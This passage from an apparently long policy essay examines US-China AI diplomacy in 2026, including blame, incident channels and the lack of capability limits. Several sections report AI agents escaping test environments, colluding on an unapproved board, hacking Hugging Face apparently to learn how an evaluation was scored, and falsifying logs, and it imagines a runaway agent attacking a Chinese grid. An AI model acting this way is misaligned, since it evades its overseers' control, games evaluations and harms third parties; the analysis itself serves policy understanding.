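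Chinese regulators have described loss of control in much more detail. In September 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China wrote that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and seek power on its own, according to Realtid's *Kina rustar för att AI ska slita sig*, a Swedish article that draws on Reuters. A year later the agency added that an AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence. Guidelines from May 2026 require developers of AI agents to be able to detect, block and reverse an agent's mistakes. These documents are good evidence that part of the Chinese government takes the danger seriously, though they call for developers to keep control of their systems without calling for them to stop building better ones.

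The same agency's magazine published a different account on September 13, 2026. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers," in David Cowhig's translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*. The first of the six risks he listed was that hostile forces would use AI to undermine China's political system, as Martin (2026) reports in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. He named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a leap in hacking ability, but did not claim that anyone had used them against China. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, took the article to mean that Beijing would never trade political security for an international safety agreement (Infobae, *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros*, 2026).

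Neither the diplomats nor the spy chief can speak for the whole government. Diplomats have reason to sound cooperative in front of foreigners, and a spy chief's job is to find foreign threats. The two views are also compatible, since Xi could sincerely want humans to control AI and also want those humans to be Chinese.

### Three ways to blame the rival

A government can turn a shared danger into an accusation by calling its rival careless. In September 2025 a testing center in the US Commerce Department reported that AI agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were about twelve times as likely as American ones to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. Realtid reports that, more recently, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got past the barriers of a British government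 test environment. American models did similar things in 2026, so Beijing could make the same accusation. But carelessness is the easiest of the three complaints to fix, because a government that really worries about a rival's safety methods can offer it better ones.

Governments also accuse a rival's AI of serving its regime. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance warned that countries partnering with authoritarian governments on AI would be chaining themselves to a master who wanted to seize their information infrastructure, as Trend's *Čína sa ohradila voči politizácii technológií a obchodu* reports. Beijing replied that it opposed drawing ideological lines. Yet Chinese rules have required generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023, and American companies advertise something comparable. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings,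 describes a belief that American firms build technology that promotes the country's culture, values and interests.

The remaining accusation is that a rival's warnings are a trick to slow its competitors down. China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The next day, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and said all parties should work together. Guo rejected Amodei's warnings about China but did not say whether Beijing shared Amodei's fear of AI. Chen made the accusation more generally, writing that countries with an advantage in AI may invoke national security to restrict technology and monopolize standards (The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic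 CEO urges brakes*).

On the same Monday that Guo spoke, Trump said that calls for his administration to slow AI down were part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. A newspaper in Beijing, by contrast, treated a proposed slowdown as a plot against China.

A warning can be true and still serve the interests of the person who gives it. Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, asked how safety cooperation would look to Beijing if Washington also restricted China's access to computing power. Amodei's essay supported both cooperation and restrictions, so it gave no answer likely to satisfy the Global Times. A warning would be harder to dismiss if it came with a limit that burdened the country giving it at least as much as its rival.

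### A runaway agent that looks like a state attack

Blame could be most dangerous after an accident. Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American laboratory and breaks into the network of a Chinese electricity company. Chinese investigators find that the intruder used stolen passwords and previously unknown software flaws, and that the traffic came from American servers. An American intelligence agency using the same model could have left the same evidence. The laboratory's records might show whether the break-in was deliberate, but they are in the United States, and the laboratory may not yet know that its agent has escaped.

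The victim can do some of this work alone. Realtid reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into the American company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face analyzed the intrusion with a Chinese model because more restricted American models proved less useful. Such an analysis can reconstruct what an attacker did, but it is much less likely to reveal whether anyone ordered the attack.

An obvious trail might change Beijing's mind, as an invented example shows. Beijing at first sees a 90 percent chance that the attack was deliberate and a 10 percent chance that it was a runaway agent. It then finds that the traffic leads straight back to the laboratory. A spy agency would seldom be so clumsy, so Beijing puts the chance of such a trail at 10 percent if the attack was deliberate and 80 percent if it was a runaway agent. The probability that the attack was deliberate falls to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.08),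 or about 53 percent.

Washington now contacts Beijing. How much this helps depends on what Beijing thinks a guilty government would have done:

| What Washington does | Chance of this if the attack was deliberate | Chance if it was an accident | Beijing's new estimate that it was deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says it was an accident, as Beijing expects any attacker to | 90% | 90% | 53% |
| Says it was an accident, when Beijing thinks an attacker might well stay silent | 50% | 90% | 38% |
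| Also hands over a list of the stolen files and a way to remove the agent | 5% | 90% | 6% |

Words alone may achieve nothing, but the list and the removal method are convincing because a spy agency that handed them over would lose the access it had just gained. An honest government might also hesitate to share them, since explaining how an American model got in could teach Chinese hackers to do the same elsewhere.

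Bessent said the new dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems," and an incident channel could prevent this kind of misunderstanding. But InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that when the two governments announced the channel, they had not made clear which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share.

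Chen's article suggests how his ministry might approach such a case. He wrote that "some countries and organizations" could now find software flaws rapidly and in large numbers, which groups governments with companies. An investigator who groups them this way may see little difference between an agent launched by an agency and one launched by a laboratory, and may not consider that nobody launched it. Even if Beijing accepted that the attack was an accident, it could still accuse Washington of carelessness.

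A government could also falsely blame a runaway agent when its own deliberate attack went wrong. If it were caught lying, other states would not believe it after a real accident.

### Who built the race narrative

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), argues that the story of a US-China race for dominance through AI began as a fiction and in important respects remains one. He writes that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that almost nobody outside the West promotes the stronger versions of the story. Many of its promoters stand to gain from investment and permissive rules. In his view, the real race to artificial general intelligence is among companies, most of them American.

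Companies have used the rivalry with China to argue against regulation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that OpenAI argued that rules on its use of copyrighted material would hurt America's chances against China. According to Lawfare, when Congress considered blocking state AI laws, a lobbyist said that a patchwork of them would slow the country down in its race with China, and advertisements warned that "we can't let China get the upper hand." The study of Senate hearings found that industry witnesses first linked lightly regulated AI to American values and that several senators then took up the idea. That order suggests the witnesses influenced the senators, but it is weak evidence because witnesses at a hearing normally speak before most senators question them.

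Some of the people who describe AI as a race worry about China for reasons other than profit. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Republican senator Ted Cruz saying that "America has to beat China in the AI race" and Democratic senator Maria Cantwell saying much the same. Joe Biden insisted in his farewell address that America, not China, must lead. His senior officials were blunter in private, according to journalists quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, and weighed every move by whether it would keep China from "beating us to the AI punch." *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of earlier writing, concludes that officials and policy commentators drive the narrative largely because AI has military uses. These examples count against the idea that companies invented the race, but much less against the idea that Americans did, since nearly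 all of these people are American.

The Chinese evidence fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument less well. In 2017, years before Washington restricted chip exports to China, China's State Council set the goal of making the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Chen's article quotes Xi on "seizing the initiative in global scientific and technological competition." But Chen wrote after nearly four years of American chip controls, and his talk of rivalry may partly be a response to them. China's largest AI program also looks more like an economic policy than a rush to build superintelligence. Cowhig describes it as a plan to spread AI through industry, science, schools, hospitals and government.

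Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right that Americans did most to popularize the idea of a race to superintelligence, and that China had not clearly joined one. But China is still competing in AI. Rendall and colleagues warn that belief in a race could push China into one, so the story may have become true even if it was false at first.

### When fear of the rival is correct

Those who blame a rival are sometimes responding to a real danger. The Chinese government subjects Uighurs in Xinjiang to AI-enabled surveillance and detention, as Hine notes in *AI's Great Power Paradox*, so people who fear what Beijing would do with better AI are generalizing from what it already does. Chen's worries also have a basis. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that American intelligence had broken into the networks of the Chinese company Huawei, and Anthropic and OpenAI themselves thought their best hacking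 models too dangerous to release freely.

In all of these cases the AI or the software does what its owner wants, so the danger from a rival's AI is separate from the danger of uncontrolled AI. A government can be right about both dangers, but it would be wrong to treat evidence about one as evidence about the other. China's conduct in Xinjiang is a reason to fear Chinese power, but it is not evidence about whether Chinese engineers would lose control of a superintelligence sooner than American ones. A government that confuses the two dangers may conclude that AI becomes safe once its own side is winning.

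A justified fear of a rival makes restraint harder, but it need not rule out an agreement on superintelligence. The surveillance cameras in Xinjiang and the tools used to break into Huawei required nothing close to superintelligence, so a ban on building it would leave both governments free to keep accusing each other of surveillance and espionage. An American president could sign the ban without trusting Beijing with the AI it already has, provided inspectors could show that China was not building superintelligence.

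## What Washington and Beijing did as AI incidents mounted

Washington and Beijing have reached several limited agreements on AI since 2023, but neither has proposed a ban on superintelligence. In that time, the evidence that AI can escape control has come to include real break-ins as well as staged tests. If the common-enemy hypothesis is right, the agreements should have become more demanding as the evidence grew.

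### Before the break-ins

In November 2023 the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with 26 other countries and the European Union, at a summit in England. The signatories agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and named problems of control as one possible cause. They promised to study the risks and keep meeting, but did not commit to limiting AI development.

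The two governments held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Chinese delegates dismissed fears of runaway AI and complained about American restrictions, while the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI. The meeting produced no joint statement, and no second round followed. That year each country also co-sponsored the other's nonbinding resolution on AI at the UN General Assembly.

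In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This came closer to restraint than the two governments' earlier steps on AI, because it ruled out a use of the technology. But Washington had already adopted that policy for its own forces in 2022, neither government had said it wanted a machine to make the decision, and neither could check what the other's launch system did.

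Biden left office two months later. At the next big AI summit, in Paris in February 2025, China signed the joint statement and the United States refused. The two governments then held no formal talks on AI until September 2026. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) describes those talks as the first under Trump. Contact between the two governments on AI therefore shrank in 2025, although AI was becoming more capable.

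### What the incidents taught governments

The most serious incident of 2026 occurred in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to share AI models, during an evaluation of the agents' hacking skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to learn how the evaluation was scored. The agents also tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs, according to VOA.

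The attack ran from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI concluded only on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report. So for about a week after the attack ended, OpenAI seems not to have known that it was responsible. If the victim had been Chinese, Washington would have had no explanation to give Beijing during that week.

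Other incidents were smaller. Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, VOA reports. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

These incidents made the hypothesis's first premise, that the danger is real and near, much easier to believe. After Kimi K3 escaped from its British test environment, developers in both countries had experienced such incidents, which should have made it harder to blame only the rival. But nobody seems to have died in any of them, and in the main case the company regained control within days of identifying its agents. A government could reasonably conclude that agents need stronger containment without concluding that it should stop making them more capable.

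### The September summit

Before the attack, the two governments had already decided to talk. At their May summit in Beijing, Trump and Xi agreed to open talks on AI, and by July 21 officials were planning a September meeting, according to the Washington Examiner. The attack may still have influenced what they discussed.

On September 20, Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Scott Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. The two teams held trade talks and also discussed AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent focused on creating a communication channel for AI incidents.

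Xi visited the United States from September 23 to 25, and the White House published its account of the visit late on the last day. According to that account, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries had established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due "by November 2026." They had also agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents."

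Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) describes the same two steps but calls the first the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and the second a channel for "AI incidents." The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence," but the Chinese list doesn't use it. The difference matters little in practice, since both governments mean AI in general. It would matter if they tried to limit superintelligence in the usual sense, because an official could then point to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that had never discussed it.

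AI was the seventh of eight items on the Chinese list. The same document says the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible." The memorandum could also help after an AI accident, although the document doesn't connect it to AI.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, and that American officials had announced their plans for the incident line before the leaders met. They think Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before a crisis comes.

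### What would set off a warning

Specialists whom VOA interviewed suggested different triggers for using the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

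An attack like the one on Hugging Face would clearly meet Triolo's test if it hit a Chinese company, but it might not meet Chan's. A low threshold would give early warning, but countries would have to admit many small incidents, and each admission might reveal something about their best models or weakest networks. With a high threshold, the first warning might come only after the hospital had shut down.

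Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behavior during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. The channel can help much more with accidents than with attacks, because a government is unlikely to report an attack of its own.

Triolo also points out that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on a threshold and probably assign technical staff to the work. Even these steps would not have been enough in July, when OpenAI took a week to identify its own agents. How useful the channel is depends partly on how well developers monitor their systems, because they can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

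### What Shenzhen added

In his November 10 speech in New York, Bessent raised the exchange of testing methods and said the leaders' next meeting would advance the dialogue. He also warned that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences and that their interests would not always coincide, The Straits Times reports.

Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. The rule covers overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

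Trump and Xi met on November 19 in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account also included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that neither side announced a major breakthrough.

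The most specific result came out the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions." Neither government put this in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither has explained how it would work.

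Officers are taking part whether they study the evidence for an hour before approving a strike or approve fifty strikes in ten minutes because the software recommends them. The word "major" also leaves out an unknown number of smaller operations. Kitsch Liao, of the Atlantic Council, told VOA that the Chinese military has looked to AI as a way to decide faster than its opponents. He fears that commanders under pressure will come to rely on AI recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

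In the same interview, Bessent said that the United States "must stay ahead" and called Chinese models dangerous. He thought the best defense against them was for American laboratories to keep working at the frontier. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) also reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, five days after Xi's visit to Washington ended. Such a command is compatible with a rule that a human approves major actions, but the rule evidently did not require either government to cancel a program.

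Trump announced "joint guardrails" after the trip and told Fox News that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes," according to Frudd. His tone had changed since Xi's September visit, when he wrote that the technology should be left as it was, as ABC Color's *China y EEUU alcanzan acuerdo sobre carbón y establecen canal de diálogo* (2026) reports. But he also told Fox he would not accept regulations that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value." A halt to more powerful systems would very likely cost investors at least that much, so his condition seems to rule one out.

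Since Shenzhen, neither government appears to have announced that the incident channel is working, said what would trigger it, or reported any exchange of testing methods.

### Talk, warning, testing and restraint

The steps differ greatly in how much they ask of either side.

| Step | Kind | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Talk | Signed by both, with no limits on either |
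| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Talk | One meeting |
| Statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Restraint in use | A promise with no means of checking it |
| Agreement to hold AI talks, May 2026 | Talk | Led to the September discussions |
| AI or "Super Intelligence" Dialogue, September 2026 | Talk | Established, with a further exchange due in November |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Warning | Agreed, with no published threshold or procedure |
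| Exchange of testing practices, November 2026 | Testing methods | Expected by Bessent, with no exchange announced |
| Understanding on military AI, November 2026 | Restraint in use | Spoken, with no means of checking it |
| A limit on building, training or releasing AI | Restraint in capability | None |

The two promises listed under restraint in use fall short of what the hypothesis predicts. Both leave each government free to build any system it likes as long as a person makes the final decision. They also address a different fear, that a machine will judge badly in a crisis. A general may have that fear whether or not he thinks AI could one day escape everyone's control.

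The last row is empty. The only new limit on capability since the July attack is the American chip rule, which restricts China rather than the United States. One would expect such a rule from a government that fears China's AI more than its own.

OpenAI came closer to restraint than either government did. Axios reported in August that the company had paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, in which an AI got out of control. Neither government ordered the pause, and no rival state offered anything in return.

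### A beginning or close to the limit

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. This fits the game models, in which a state slightly behind may still race when the leader would rather pause. McGuire still thinks talks could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

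Sisson expected no breakthrough in November either, but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University, called a conversation about risk "the low-hanging fruit." He wants each country to explain how it sees the dangers of advanced AI and what it can do within its own system to reduce them.

The disagreement had already appeared after the May summit. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded that strategic competition was unchanged and that future meetings would manage tensions without resolving the main conflicts. A more hopeful analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising." Specialists consulted by Stanford University's DigiChina project were less sure what the new channels would achieve (*What Trump and Xi achieved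 in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*).

These views are partly compatible. A hotline could be the first of many steps and also the most that two suspicious governments will accept this year. The disagreement is over what limits cooperation. Regular meetings should lead to further steps if officials hold back mainly because they are unfamiliar with the risks and with each other, but even monthly meetings may not if the cause is that each side still hopes to win.

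Events since September slightly support McGuire's view. The leaders met again and added only a spoken understanding. But two months is a short time to set up a channel like this. The Cold War hotline took about ten weeks to open after the two sides had signed a detailed agreement, and the new channel also needs a definition of an AI incident. If it still has no threshold or staff by next summer, McGuire's view will look much stronger.

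### Other reasons to hold talks

Governments can set up a dialogue on AI danger without being very afraid of it. The simplest alternative explanation is trade. Both governments had a strong reason to keep relations friendly, and a dialogue on AI was an easy way to do so. The same officials negotiated trade and AI, and in September the governments announced the AI dialogue alongside a plan for lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and Chinese purchases of American coal. They also extended their trade truce until January 10, 2027.

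The November chip rule offers a small test of this explanation. If the AI talks were only a by-product of good trade relations, a new trade dispute should have damaged them. Yet Trump and Xi apparently reached their understanding on military AI three days after Washington tightened the chip restrictions. Fear of AI may have kept the two sides discussing it, or the understanding may have required so little of them that neither saw a reason to refuse. China also wanted to stop further export controls, and one economist quoted in The Straits Times called Trump "Xi's best option" for doing so.

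The leaders also needed something to announce. They had planned four meetings in one year, and AFP described the September visit as more pomp than substance, with the promise of further talks as perhaps its biggest result. Officials can announce a dialogue before deciding what it will do, which would explain why the incident channel had two names before it had a threshold. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen, said both sides may prefer to begin with farm trade, which he considered much simpler than AI or chips.

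According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, especially after Beijing formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. But exchanging views would do little to stop a rival from overtaking. A government with that aim would ask for a limit, which Washington has not publicly done.

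Pressure from AI laboratories explains less of what the two governments did than one might expect. When Amodei published his call for a slower pace on September 12, the governments had already been planning their talks for months. Trump rejected the call, though Washington did tighten chip controls, as Amodei had also asked. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, warned on November 22, three days after the Shenzhen meeting, that humans were unlikely to stay in control of a vastly smarter AI. VOA reports that his essay led Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, to call for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, so such warnings may affect later policy.

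None of these motives explains well why the governments chose an incident channel in particular. Trade negotiators who only wanted a friendly announcement could have created a working group on medical AI. A line for reporting runaway systems makes sense if at least some officials on both sides expect to need it. Most likely, concern about accidents shaped the agreement, while trade and the summit calendar made it easy to reach.

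### Predictions before and after July

In the five months from early July, Washington and Beijing talked more, set no limits on capability, and kept competing over chips, as a skeptic of the common-enemy hypothesis would have expected. There were also accusations, including the Chinese security minister's article about American hacking models. Another skeptic, who thinks a shared threat makes rivals more hostile, would have expected these to push the talks aside, but the talks continued.

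The US and Chinese governments held one round of AI talks in 2024 and none in 2025. In 2026, their leaders discussed AI at three meetings and agreed on a way to report accidents. A cautious supporter of the idea that shared danger leads to restraint might have predicted only this more frequent and more specific contact, but a confident one would have expected at least one joint limit after hundreds of AI agents attacked a company on their own initiative.

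The lack of restraint so far is only weak evidence against the hypothesis. Suppose someone gave the hypothesis an even chance in July, and put the chance of a joint limit by the end of November at 20 percent if it was true and 2 percent if it was false. Seeing no limit should lower their estimate from 50 to about 45 percent. Governments rarely agree on anything difficult in five months, and the July attack did far less damage than the catastrophe the hypothesis is about.

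But if supporters dismiss every accident as too small to produce restraint, no record could ever count against them. They should say in advance how large an accident would be enough and how soon afterward they would expect the governments to act. If a runaway agent shut down hospitals in both countries and neither government limited AI capability within a year, that would be much harder to explain away.

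Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the Group of 20 (G20) summit in Miami. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, reported in July that Washington had stripped down the summit's agenda and saw it mainly as a setting for that meeting. Neither government has announced anything on AI for Miami. A published threshold for the incident channel would support the view that September was a beginning, and even a short joint delay in training more powerful systems would be the first restraint of the kind the hypothesis predicts. According to AsiaOne, negotiators still have to complete the tariff cuts and decide what happens to the trade truce in January.
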